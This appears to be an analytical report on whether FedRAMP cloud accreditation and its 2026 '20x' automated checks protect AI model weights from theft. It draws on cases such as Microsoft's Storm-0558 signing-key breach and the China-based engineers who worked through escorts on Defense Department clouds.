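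Several other changes would have helped with GCC High. The scope rule now comes with a requirement to document information flows. Assessors must examine security measures at a technical level, by reading code where appropriate, and FedRAMP tells them not to "simply review documentation or screenshots". A provider cannot apply with an assessment more than nine months old, even if an assessor has since reviewed the changes. While an application is pending, the provider must demonstrate continuous progress, which would be hard during a standoff of several years.

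However, the argument over how detailed a diagram must be could easily recur. FedRAMP no longer supplies templates, and it tells assessors that a requirement they cannot find on its website "does not exist". This protects providers from invented demands, but it also gives an uncooperative provider grounds to refuse to answer a detailed question that no rule covers.

On the agency path, a provider still needs a signed authorization from its sponsoring agency before it can apply, so agencies can still come to depend on a product before FedRAMP has finished reviewing it. For now, this path is the only way to obtain Class D, which Palantir's platform for Claude holds.

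### Whether payment distorts the results

Assessors have a potential conflict of interest because a provider can take its business elsewhere if they report serious faults. FedRAMP took this seriously enough to encourage assessors to tell its reviewers in confidence about problems they were unwilling to raise with clients or put in official reports.

A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that in 2020 both Coalfire and Kratos used this back channel to admit that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed from Microsoft. If so, Kratos recommended a product that it privately thought it could not assess properly. Kratos stands by its recommendation and "absolutely refutes" the idea that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. It also says that Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. Coalfire declined to comment.

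GSA says that the system creates no inherent conflict for professional auditors who meet ethical and contractual standards, and that assessors should state such problems in formal findings. That is the right procedure, but the need for a back channel suggests that assessors did not always follow it. The 2026 rules make disagreements easier to record by giving them a place in the package. But the client handles the document, and assessors are expected to explain their concerns to FedRAMP alongside the client. A firm that was afraid to criticize Microsoft openly in 2020 would still have much the same reason to stay quiet.

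Payment does not explain everything that went wrong, though, because evaluators whom Microsoft did not pay also approved GCC High:

| Evaluator | Paid by Microsoft? | Other pressures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kratos | Yes | Needed to keep FedRAMP's recognition | Recommended approval |
| Justice Department | No | Wanted to move to the cloud, and later depended on the product | Approved |
| FedRAMP's first team | No | Microsoft and agencies wanted a quick approval | Ended the review |
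| FedRAMP's second team | No | More agencies depended on the product | Recorded a lack of confidence, then favored approval |

The Justice Department had no fee at stake, but it had committed itself to the product. Rogers joined Microsoft in 2025, and the company says there was "absolutely no connection" between her hiring and her decisions on GCC High. FedRAMP's second team wrote a frank assessment and still favored approval because refusing would have been disruptive. An assessor paid by the government would have faced the same missing diagrams, but it could have put the problem in its official report without risking the client's business.

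The best evidence on payment comes from pollution auditing. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

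The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of payment. A smokestack reading is also easier to repeat than a judgment about a cloud service. But the experiment suggests a practical reform in which FedRAMP collects fees from providers, assigns the assessors itself and retests a sample of their work.

### Prosecutions for false claims

An honest assessor can still be deceived. In December 2025 a federal grand jury indicted a former senior manager at a Virginia-based contractor, which ProPublica identifies as Accenture, over a cloud platform used by the Army and other government customers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025), the manager falsely claimed that the platform met the FedRAMP High baseline and the Defense Department's impact levels 4 and 5. The indictment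 alleges that the platform lacked required access controls, logging and monitoring.

The manager also allegedly hid faults from outside assessors in 2020 and 2021, and told colleagues to conceal the system's true state during tests and demonstrations. The charges are two counts of wire fraud, one of major government fraud and two of obstructing a federal audit. The manager has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which says it reported the matter to the government itself.

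The government more often pursues companies under the False Claims Act, a civil law that lets it recover money from those who make false claims for payment. Hogan Lovells' *DOJ brings individual criminal charges for FedRAMP fraud* describes several cybersecurity settlements in 2025 over missing NIST controls, gaps in FedRAMP compliance and inaccurate reporting. There is no public sign of a case against Microsoft or anyone else involved in approving GCC High.

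What a provider writes in its package carries some weight because a deliberate lie can lead to a prison sentence. The threat of prosecution works less well against omissions and vague answers, which were the main complaints about GCC High. It also depends on someone discovering the lie. If Accenture's account is right, the alleged fraud came to light because the company reported it, not because an assessor caught it.

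### The government's second reading

Government staff read the package after the assessor has finished, and with GCC High they found the problem. Two separate FedRAMP teams reached a similar conclusion four years into the product's use, but FedRAMP's leadership then approved it anyway. Tony Sager, a former computer scientist at the National Security Agency, called the outcome "security theater", which is too harsh on the reviewers, who did serious work and wrote down what they found.

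FedRAMP probably could not examine many products this closely. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that the program had about two dozen employees left. If 24 employees each worked 1,800 hours a year and only reviewed packages, they could complete 90 reviews a year like the first one of GCC High, at 480 hours each. FedRAMP has more than 650 certified services. Most products are simpler than GCC High, and FedRAMP hopes that automated evidence will reduce the work, but few packages are likely to get that much attention.

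FedRAMP has also changed its view of what the second review is for. In its 2024 memorandum, the White House said the program "must be an expert program" able to analyze and validate providers' security claims. GSA now says FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have enough information to decide for themselves. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who co-wrote the memorandum, objects that the public doesn't expect FedRAMP to be "just a paper-pusher" when something goes wrong.

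Agencies have to read what providers send them to make the judgment, and their record is mixed. Around the time GCC High reached FedRAMP, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that agencies' reviews of cloud products were sometimes poor. FedRAMP had approved many of those packages despite missing details.

GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026) examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies:

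- The agencies had reviewed the provider's monitoring reports for six of the eight systems.
- They met all of GAO's criteria for monitoring on only three.
- The Department of Veterans Affairs could not show that it collected or reviewed audit logs for either of its systems, although its own policy required it to collect them.
- The Small Business Administration had an unsigned security plan for one system. Its officials promised a signed copy but never sent one.

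The Department of Transportation met every criterion for both of its systems, so the criteria can be met. GAO's sample is too small to represent the whole government, and GAO audited the agencies, not the private assessors. Still, its findings are not encouraging for a product like GCC High, which FedRAMP approved with a warning that agencies should study the package carefully.

### Relying on a host's assessment

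Anyone reassured by the accreditation of Claude on Amazon's or Google's cloud, or of OpenAI's models on Microsoft's, is trusting a similar process without seeing the authorization package. Agencies can at least request it. The public could see that GCC High was authorized, but it learned of the reviewers' doubts only because someone gave internal records to reporters, more than a year after the approval. An outsider therefore can't tell from a product's status whether its reviewers were satisfied or had given up.

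Other hosts may be less opaque than Microsoft was. It is mildly reassuring that the reviewers commented favorably on Amazon and Google, the two companies that host Claude for government customers. Their complaints about Microsoft concerned Office 365, so they are not direct evidence about Azure OpenAI, which is a separate service.

FedRAMP's reviewers wanted diagrams showing where government email was encrypted on its way between servers. Even a complete set would not show how exposed model weights are to theft. To judge that, reviewers would need to know where a host decrypts the weights, which administrators can read them at that point, and how many copies exist. FedRAMP's rules give them reason to ask only to the extent that the answers affect agency data. If Microsoft could go years without fully answering questions about data that FedRAMP exists to protect, a host would find it much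 easier to avoid questions about weights.

The pressure to approve products that agencies already use may also apply to AI. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, compares the Trump administration's deals for discounted AI tools with the free security upgrade that Microsoft offered agencies several years earlier, and warns that there is "no such thing as a free lunch". OpenAI avoided GCC High's problem with ChatGPT by taking the program path, which did not require an agency to adopt the product first. But if agencies build their daily work around a model, FedRAMP will find it hard to withdraw the certification later. It would have even less reason to withdraw it if a thief had copied the weights but left the agencies' data alone.

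## Accredited Microsoft services and state-backed intruders, 2023 to 2025

Foreign intelligence services are among the groups most likely to steal model weights, and two episodes at Microsoft give some idea of how accredited cloud services fare against them. In 2023 a Chinese espionage group read the email of senior US officials. In 2025 reporters revealed that engineers in China had helped maintain Defense Department clouds for about a decade. The engineers' position would have been useful to a spy, but only the 2023 episode was a known intrusion, and there is no public evidence that the engineers stole or damaged anything.

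When an accredited service fails, the weakness may be a system outside the assessment scope, a control that assessors wrongly accepted as met, or a missing safeguard that no control required. The first calls for a wider scope, the second for better assessment, and the third for new requirements.

### The theft of Microsoft's signing key

The fullest account of the 2023 intrusion is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a panel of government and industry experts, investigated major incidents until the Trump administration disbanded it. Microsoft calls the intruders Storm-0558. Google has linked at least one entity tied to the group to a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. The attackers in that campaign tried to find out where companies kept their cryptographic keys.

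When someone signs in to a cloud mail service, the provider issues a token, a piece of data that proves to the mail server who is asking. The provider signs each token with a secret key, so anyone who has the key can forge tokens. The intrusion worked as follows:

1. Microsoft created a signing key for consumer accounts in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It delayed the retirement, and after a major outage linked to its manual process for replacing keys, it stopped replacing consumer keys at all.
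2. Storm-0558 obtained the 2016 key.
3. Microsoft had published a shared list of valid keys for consumer and business accounts without properly updating its software to tell them apart. Exchange Online, the business mail service, therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key.
4. From May 2023, the group forged tokens and used them to download mail.

The key could open essentially any Exchange Online account. The group used it selectively, on 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the commerce secretary, the US ambassador to China and a member of Congress. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, around the time of the secretary of state's trip to Beijing.

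Microsoft did not detect any of this. State Department staff noticed the intrusion in mid-June through an alert they had written themselves, called "Big Yellow Taxi". It flagged unusual access to mailboxes using a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium license, and few if any of the other victims had that license. The Commerce Department learned of its breach from Microsoft a week later. It could not fully reconstruct what had happened, because Microsoft had not collected that log for customers without the license.

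Microsoft also could not explain how the group got the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and an attack with a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file a computer saves when a program fails. Microsoft soon realized that it had no crash dump containing the key, but it corrected the statement only after six months and repeated questions from the board. At the end of the board's review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the theft happened.

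Like a weight file, the stolen key was one of its owner's most valuable secrets, and a thief could copy it without disturbing the original. But Microsoft could cancel the key once it knew about the theft, and it found out only because the group used the key on systems that a customer was watching. A developer would have neither advantage if someone stole its weights, though a weight file takes much longer to copy than a key.

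The board noted that the State Department had one of Microsoft's government licenses but did not name the accredited product or its level. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) identified the product as GCC, the cheaper counterpart to GCC High. ProPublica had reported earlier that FedRAMP approved GCC at Moderate, the same level as ChatGPT's certification, though GCC went through the older assessment route.

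### What the accreditation missed

Several weaknesses together made the intrusion possible. Microsoft's authorization package is not public, so how each one related to the assessment is partly inference.

| Weakness | Probable relation to the assessment |
|---|---|
| Poor protection of the consumer key | Outside the scope |
| Exchange Online's acceptance of consumer keys | In scope, in a control assessed as met |
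| Failure to replace or flag old keys | Not clearly required by any control |
| Detailed mailbox logs only for premium customers | Not required |

The consumer key system served personal accounts and could affect government mail only through a flaw that nobody knew about, so an assessor of a government mail product would have had little reason to examine it. FedRAMP's current scope rule covers anything likely to affect agency data, but a provider will leave out a system if it doesn't know the system is connected to that data. An AI developer could make the same mistake if a neglected system offered an unnoticed way into its weight store.

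Old keys stayed valid because NIST's key management control, SC-12, lets each organization set its own requirements. The board found that government compliance rules "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance". It recommended that NIST add such practices to SP 800-53 and that FedRAMP reexamine older, widely used products. It also wanted FedRAMP to convene government experts for special reviews in high-impact cases and to make providers give customers better logs at no extra charge.

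Other cloud companies already had stronger protections. Google recorded many of the credentials it issued in a database, so it could recognize one it had not issued. Amazon gave each customer separate keys for its users and limited each signed request to a specific action. Microsoft signed tokens for all its consumer accounts with a single key. Amazon and Google also held FedRAMP authorizations, so a customer comparing accreditations would not have learned of this difference. The board said the others had improved their defenses in response to the 2009 attacks, not to satisfy an assessor.

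The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It was also troubled by a separate incident that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024. A group that the US government attributes to Russian foreign intelligence had read sensitive corporate email, and Microsoft later said the group had also reached some of the company's source code and internal systems. Those systems are more similar than government email to the places where an AI developer keeps research copies of its weights, and they were probably outside the scope of any FedRAMP assessment.

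### Engineers in China and their escorts

Defense Department rules on who could work on its clouds seemed strict. The January 2025 version of DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* limited access to systems holding IL4 and IL5 data to US citizens, nationals and other "U.S. persons", a legal category that includes permanent residents. It stated that "No Foreign persons may have such access".

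Microsoft relied on engineers around the world, including in China, and replacing them with Americans would have been expensive, so it created what it called digital escorts. ProPublica described the process in July 2025. An engineer in China would ask to work on a problem, meet an escort in the United States by video call, and send commands for the escort to paste into the government cloud.

The escorts had security clearances but often lacked the skill to judge what they were pasting. One staffing company advertised the job starting at $18 an hour and listed specific technical skills as preferred but not required. Its team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions with engineers in China each month. A former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system acknowledged that escorts "would have no idea" if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. Microsoft said it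 also relied on safeguards such as automated code reviews and an internal approval process.

DISA maintained that the escorted experts had no hands-on access and only advised authorized administrators. This is a defensible reading of "access" in the rule, but it gives little assurance if the administrator cannot understand the advice. DISA's guide mentioned escorts for people such as janitors, who enter server rooms but have no electronic access. An escort can monitor a janitor's physical actions much more easily than he can recognize harmful code.

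Microsoft says it told the government about escorting. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that the company submitted to DISA in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through, Microsoft explained that a screened operator would escort any "non-screened personnel" who needed access. Microsoft did not mention China or foreign engineers, or say that the escorts could be contractors. DISA accepted the plan. Microsoft had demonstrated the process to Kratos, its assessor, but not directly to federal officials. Kratos did not answer when ProPublica asked whether its staff knew that unscreened personnel could include foreigners.

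The department already had a relevant rule and had received a warning, so John Sherman, its former chief information officer, was too generous to it when he called this a case of "not asking the perfect question to the vendor". A former contractor complained about the escorts in 2024, and the complaint reached DISA's inspector general, who closed the case and referred it to management.

The weakness was in scope because the engineers were maintaining the accredited cloud itself. An existing NIST control enhancement, MA-5(1), also covered it. For maintenance by people without the right clearances or citizenship, it calls for escorts who are "fully cleared, have appropriate access authorizations, and are technically qualified". The escorts were cleared, but many apparently were not technically qualified. An assessor could have caught this without any new control, probably within a day, by watching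 several sessions and asking the escorts to explain the commands.

### What the Defense Department changed

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department clouds in July 2025, within days of the first report. ProPublica reported that in August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern to the company, an investigation into whether the engineers had tampered with any code, and an outside audit. Hegseth said the program "was designed to comply with contracting rules" but had exposed the department to unacceptable risk.

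In September the department revised its guide. ProPublica reported that foreign workers now had to come from "non-adversarial countries" and that their escorts had to be technically qualified in the system involved. Providers also had to log each session's participants, their countries of origin, and the commands they ran.

The January guide had barred all foreigners from access at IL4 and IL5. The revision's written rules were looser in that respect, but it was stricter in practice because the department now acknowledged that escorting took place and set conditions for it. The logs may be the most useful change for security, since an investigator could use them to check what an engineer had done even if the escort had not understood it.

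Congress then went further in the annual defense law signed that December, which bans people in China and other adversarial countries from the department's clouds, according to Dudley and Burke (2025), *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*. The countries include Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the ban applies even when a US citizen supervises, according to GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*. The department must also review its existing cloud contracts for violations.

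These changes protect the department's clouds and any weights stored there, but they do not cover a host's commercial cloud, where a developer may keep other copies. The reassurances ProPublica received from other companies also cover only government work. Amazon said it does not use staff in China "to support federal contracts", and Google said the people who maintain its sensitive government systems meet the government's location, citizenship and clearance requirements.

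### Audits of the standards themselves

Two episodes at one company are a small sample. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for weaknesses more systematically in *Compliance Cautions*, an audit of three US security standards covering federal tax information, payment cards and the electric grid. None of these is FedRAMP, but the tax standard draws on SP 800-53. According to the team's presentation of the work, six researchers read the standards line by line and asked what could still go wrong in an organization that complied perfectly.

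They found 148 issues of varying severity. They then asked experts at organizations that used the standards to assess 49 of them:

| Experts' judgment | Issues |
|---|---|
| Present in their own organization | 36 |
| Not present there, but plausible elsewhere | 10 |
| Neither | 3 |

The experts considered 94% of the issues they assessed to be real or plausible. This is good evidence that an organization can comply fully with a standard and still have known weaknesses, especially if it uses the standard as a literal checklist. The researchers also found no clear process for reporting faults in a standard to the body that maintains it, so a gap that one company discovers may remain in the rules for everyone else.

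The audit does not show how much compliance reduces the risk of a breach. The researchers counted problems in standards, not successful attacks, and the experts assessed only a third of those problems. An organization could have all 36 confirmed issues and still be much safer than it was before it adopted the standard. Many organizations also do more than their standard requires. In a study published in 2022, 37 of 40 participants reported adding protections against risks they thought their compliance standards did not address.

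### How much a breach proves

The Microsoft episodes do not show that accreditation is worthless, because governments are unusually attractive targets and the public rarely hears about attacks that fail. As the invented numbers below illustrate, a much better defended service could still have the worse record.

| Per year (all numbers invented) | Accredited government service | Ordinary commercial service |
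|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts | 200 | 10 |
| Share stopped | 99% | 90% |
| Breaches | 2 | 1 |
| Share of breaches detected | 100% | 50% |
| Breaches that anyone knows about | 2 | 0.5 |

The accredited service has four times as many known breaches, even though each attempt on it is one-tenth as likely to succeed. The last two rows matter because detection varies so much. The State Department was the first of the 22 organizations to notice Storm-0558, and only Microsoft could identify most of the other victims. The intrusion might have gone on much longer if the department had not had a premium license and an alert it had built itself.

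Some breaches are also likely because there are so many accredited services. If each of FedRAMP's more than 650 certified services independently had a one in a thousand chance of a serious breach each year, the chance of at least one within three years would be 86%. One famous breach is therefore weak evidence about the average service.

A fair comparison of breach rates would match accredited services with others that hold similarly valuable data and face similar attackers. It would also need some measure of failed attempts and undetected breaches, which companies have little reason to publish. Simply counting incidents at accredited and other services could easily lead to the wrong conclusion.

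But this reasoning could excuse any failure if taken too far. The findings about causes would be troubling whatever the breach rate. Microsoft left an old key valid for years, other providers had protections that would have helped, and many escorts could not understand the commands they entered. These facts show that accreditation at Moderate, or even at IL5, does not guarantee the defenses a provider needs against a capable state, though an accredited service may still be safer than an ordinary one.

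If an accredited host has no reported theft of weights, that is only limited evidence of good security. The host may have good defenses, or nobody capable may have tried to steal the weights. A thief may also have taken a copy unnoticed, since they would not need to come back and set off an alert like the State Department's.

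## FedRAMP 20x: automated checks and the fast track for AI services

Microsoft left an old signing key valid for years, and engineers in China helped maintain Defense Department clouds for about a decade, while the services involved kept their accreditations. An assessor who examines a service once a year can easily miss such problems. FedRAMP 20x is meant to find them sooner by having participating providers, which include OpenAI, run automated checks on their own systems and share the results with FedRAMP and agencies.

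These checks would make it somewhat harder to steal weights from the machines they cover. But FedRAMP has narrowed the range of incidents that providers must report, and most of the duties that continue after certification would not reveal a theft of weights.

### How AI services moved to the front of the line

GSA announced 20x in March 2025, when FedRAMP's slowness was a serious obstacle for new companies. Final authorizations were taking more than a year and sometimes almost two, and just over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years (FedRAMP, 2025). In mid-2024, at least 75 services that agencies had already authorized were still waiting for FedRAMP's own review (FedRAMP, 2025).

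The first pilot ran from April to September 2025. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, 26 providers submitted complete packages, and those that qualified received pilot authorizations at the Low level. In December, FedRAMP (2025) announced the first participants in the second phase.

In August 2025, FedRAMP created a fast track within 20x for conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely. Under the criteria that FedRAMP (2025) published, a service had to:

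- offer features that large organizations expect, such as single sign-on and access based on staff roles
- keep customers' data separate, and keep any "model information from training on customer data" in the customer's environment unless the customer agreed otherwise
- show demand from at least five major agencies, or have a recommendation from the council of agencies' chief information officers
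- be available through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a standing purchasing program
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months

FedRAMP gave the companies it accepted extra help, let them apply outside the pilot's normal window, and did not require them to have an agency sponsor. OpenAI had earlier approached the US Agency for International Development about helping with the process, but that agency mostly shut down in early 2025, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use*.

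Only the criterion on customer data mentions information about models, and it protects customers whose data might end up in weights trained on it. It does not cover the general weights that OpenAI trained beforehand and uses for everyone, which a thief would probably want most. None of the other criteria covers how a developer protects those weights either.

### OpenAI's pilot certification and Perplexity's full one

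ChatGPT became the first service on FedRAMP's priority list on September 2, 2025, according to the changelog of FedRAMP (2026). FedRAMP's marketplace entry dates ChatGPT's certification to January 9, 2026, but OpenAI announced its Moderate authorization on April 27.

OpenAI most likely obtained a Low certification in January and moved up to Moderate by April. FedRAMP's priority list showed that OpenAI planned to complete 20x Low by early November 2025, but a government shutdown that began on October 1 and lasted about six weeks probably delayed the certification.

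The dates for Perplexity, an AI search company, fit this pattern. *Perplexity becomes second AI platform cleared for FedRAMP prioritization* (Nazzaro, 2025) reported in November 2025 that it was the second AI platform on the priority list. An earlier version of its FedRAMP marketplace entry, *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*, shows a Class B (Low) certification as of February 1, 2026. The later version shows Class C as of October 28 but still gives February 1 as the "Certified Since" date. According to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity's Platform as Class C Certified* (2026), the marketplace defines this as the date a product first became certified. OpenAI's announcement does not mention January, so the explanation for ChatGPT remains an inference.

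ChatGPT's certification also comes from the pilot. FedRAMP opened Class A of the finished program to applicants on August 3, 2026, and Classes B and C on August 31 (Bennet, 2026, *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification*). Perplexity then received the first Class C certification under the final rules. The counts below describe the marketplace in early November and come from Will (2026), *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*.

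| 20x class | Under the final rules | From the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | Not applicable |
| B (Low) | 0 | 12, including Google's Gemini for Government |
| C (Moderate) | 1, Perplexity | About 14, including ChatGPT |
| D (High) | 0 | 0 |

Nearly 100 more products had begun the process, including one from Anthropic. No product holds Class D through 20x, and FedRAMP published its proposed requirements for a Class D pilot only in October 2026. All the High certifications under which agencies use Claude therefore come from the older route.

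### How a Key Security Indicator works

On the older route, a provider mainly describes in writing how it meets each control. On 20x, it shows that it has achieved a set of security outcomes called Key Security Indicators (KSIs). FedRAMP states each indicator in a sentence or so and lists related controls from NIST's catalog. It leaves the provider to decide how to achieve the outcome, but FedRAMP sets a minimum number of automated ways to check it:

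| Class | Automated checks per indicator |
|---|---|
| A | Optional |
| B | At least one, recommended |
| C | At least two, required |
| D | At least four, required |

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires a provider to check the machines of a Class C service at least every three days. The interval is seven days for Class B, and a month for Classes C and D on the older route.

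FedRAMP distinguishes verification, which confirms that a security measure is in place, from validation, which confirms that it works. For a firewall, verification would confirm that it has the right rules, and validation would confirm that it blocks what it should, for example from figures on blocked traffic.

**Restricting network traffic** is the indicator most relevant to copying weights out of a system. Under FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), providers must keep reviewing their machines "to ensure they are appropriately configured to limit inbound and outbound network traffic". A developer might meet it as follows:

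1. Engineers keep a file of the destinations to which the servers may send data, and an automated system sets each server's firewall rules from that file.
2. One script reads the live rules on every server and compares them with the file.
3. A second script tries to send a harmless test file to a destination that is not on the list.
4. Both scripts save their results, with the time and the machines they checked, so that there is a history of passes and failures.
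5. If a check fails, the developer treats the failure as a vulnerability, which it must evaluate, track and report.

The two scripts catch different problems, which is a good reason to require more than one:

| Situation | Do the live rules match the file? | Does the firewall block the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | Yes | Yes |
| Someone adds an unapproved destination | No | Yes |
| The firewall fails and lets everything through | Yes | No |
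| A thief sends weights to an approved destination | Yes | Yes |

The last row is the most worrying for a developer, because both checks would keep passing while the thief copied the weights.

A thief could also act between checks. Copying one terabyte takes 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second. If someone opened an unapproved route for that long and then closed it, a check run every 72 hours would have about a 3% chance of catching it. Another indicator requires providers to log and monitor changes to the service, which would give them a better chance of noticing.

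In October 2026, FedRAMP added SC-7(10), the control on preventing exfiltration, to the controls related to this indicator. That is encouraging, because NIST left SC-7(10) out of all its baselines. But the indicator's changelog records only new control mappings, so a provider could probably still satisfy the indicator without testing for exfiltration.

**Ensuring least privilege** concerns who can reach the weights. For this indicator, FedRAMP's *Identity and Access Management* (2026) requires providers to use and keep reviewing access measures "to ensure each user or device can only access the resources they need". One script might list every account that can read the weight file and compare the list with the roles managers have approved. Another might sign in with a test account that lacks those roles and try to open the file.

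These checks would catch an engineer who had changed teams but kept the old permissions, which an annual review might miss for months. But they would not catch a bad decision about who needs access, and neither would an assessor who applies AC-6.

A separate, more demanding indicator covers "just-in-time" authorization, in which people receive access when a task requires it and lose it afterward. If 600 researchers each needed the weights for two hours a week, about seven accounts would have access at any moment on average, instead of 600, and each request would leave a record.

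Some indicators are broad enough to protect weights, even though FedRAMP exists to protect agency data. The indicator on securing information covers "information" in general, which would include the copy of the weights used to answer agency prompts. But FedRAMP applies the indicators only within the assessment scope, and even there it only recommends that providers apply all of them to everything. A developer could run the same scripts on its research cluster with little extra effort, but 20x doesn't require this if the cluster is out of scope.

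### What the assessor still does, and the exception for Class A

An independent assessor must examine every indicator for a Class C service at least once a year. In the network example, the assessor would check that the servers use the firewall rules the developer described, that the rules block traffic, and that the scripts test what the developer claims. FedRAMP also expects assessors to question the provider's engineers and check the answers with their own research.

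Providers may use representative samples of their machines where appropriate. This is reasonable for a thousand identical servers, but sampling could miss a neglected server that nobody knew was different.

FedRAMP concluded from the first pilot that assessments would have to "change entirely" from the traditional practice of reviewing controls one by one. Assessors now have to judge a provider's security decisions, which takes more skill. Their judgment is important for catching weak checks, because FedRAMP sets the number of checks but not their content.

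Class A instead relies on audits that companies already have. One accepted audit is SOC 2 Type II, a commercial report on how well a company's controls worked over a period of time. The audit must be from the previous 12 months. The provider must supply the complete report and explain how it addresses seven of the Key Security Indicators, including the one on network traffic.

An outsider would therefore learn little about a developer's weights from a Class A certification beyond what the developer's SOC 2 report already covered. The main exception is the explanation of the seven indicators, which agencies can read but the public generally cannot.

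### Finding and fixing flaws

After certification, a provider must keep monitoring its service and keep agencies informed. The middle column below shows the rules that FedRAMP is phasing out, and the last column shows the 2026 rules for a Class C service on the 20x route.

| Duty | Older rules | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Check for flaws | Monthly scans | Machine checks every three days |
| Fix flaws | Within 30, 90 or 180 days, by severity | Within 2 to 192 days, by harm to agencies (recommended) |
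| Report regularly | Monthly list of open risks | Monthly report on vulnerabilities, plus a wider summary every three months |
| Undergo assessment | Yearly | Yearly, covering every indicator |
| Tell agencies about significant changes | Agreement beforehand | Notice, usually afterward |
| Report incidents | Any loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | Threats to federal customer data |

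The 2026 rules on vulnerabilities apply to both routes. FedRAMP (2026) planned to make them mandatory in June 2027 but moved the date up to December 7, 2026, after CISA ordered agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws sooner.

Scans and automated checks look for weaknesses, so they are much more useful for preventing a theft than for detecting one, which they would do only by luck. They might find the vulnerability a thief had used, but a thief who signed in with a stolen password would not have needed one.

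The older rules gave providers 30 days to fix critical and high risks, 90 days for moderate ones and 180 days for low ones, according to FedRAMP. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) now requires the provider to rate each flaw from 0 to 5 by how much exploiting it could harm agencies. The provider must also judge whether an attacker could likely exploit the flaw and whether the flaw is reachable from the internet. FedRAMP recommends that a Class C provider reduce the risk from the worst flaws within two days, and a Class D provider within 12 hours.

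This is a big improvement for flaws that threaten agency data. But a provider would probably rate a flaw 0 or 1 if it exposed only the weights, and FedRAMP recommends no deadline for fixing flaws with those ratings. Under the older system, the provider would have had 30 days to fix the same flaw if it was classed as high risk.

Such flaws are probably rare on the machines that answer prompts, because someone who can copy files from those machines can often read the prompts too. They would be more likely on a separate server that stores the weights but no agency data.

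### Regular reports and annual assessments

In its quarterly summary for agencies, a provider must describe any incidents that FedRAMP requires it to report, or attest that none occurred, according to FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026).

An agency could easily misread that attestation. If someone stole the weights of a developer's best model from a research cluster and the theft did not threaten agency data, the developer could still truthfully attest that it had no reportable incidents that quarter.

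The annual assessment is also unlikely to uncover a theft. An assessor might notice a large, unexplained transfer in network records, but the assessor's job is to check whether the security measures work, and the transfer might have happened months earlier.

### Whether a new model is a significant change

FedRAMP follows NIST in defining a significant change as one likely to "substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". Under the older process, described in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, the provider discussed such a change with the agency's authorizing official and supplied an analysis of its security impact. The provider then had to file a formal request and engage an assessor, unless the two agreed that the change was routine.

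Under the 2026 rules, adding a new model is a significant change, but usually only an "adaptive" one, so a provider can now do it without outside approval and notify agencies afterward. The notice must give the reason for the change, its effect on customers, and the name of the person who approved it. FedRAMP does not require the notice to state where the provider keeps other copies of the new model's weights.

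Providers can make some other changes that affect the security of weights without formal notice. FedRAMP treats adding capacity to meet demand as routine, although new servers that run a model need copies of its weights. It also lists updating firewall rules as routine, so a developer might be able to approve a new outbound destination without notifying agencies. The developer's own logs should record both changes, but an agency that relied on formal notices would not learn of them.

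### Whether theft of weights is reportable

The older incident rule, in FedRAMP's *Incident Communication*, was much wider. It gave providers one hour to tell affected customers and FedRAMP about any suspected or confirmed incident that caused an "actual or potential loss of confidentiality, integrity, or availability of the cloud service". A weight file on the service's own machines is part of that service, so copying it would probably have counted.

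FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* (2026) limits the duty to incidents that threaten federal customer data. LexBlog, which published a legal analysis of the proposal, called the new test "significantly narrower". The likely effect on three kinds of theft is as follows:

| Theft | Reportable under the older rule? | Reportable under the 2026 rule? |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder takes over a server that answers agency prompts and copies the weights | Yes | Probably, because the intruder could also read prompts |
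| An employee copies the weights from a store that belongs to the service but holds no agency data | Probably | Probably not |
| A thief copies the weights from a research cluster outside the service | Probably not | No, unless agency data is also at risk |

Before the change, an agency would have had a good chance of learning about the theft in the second row within an hour, but now it might read about it in the news. Even the wider rule applied only to the service, so it would not have covered thefts of research copies, as the third row shows.

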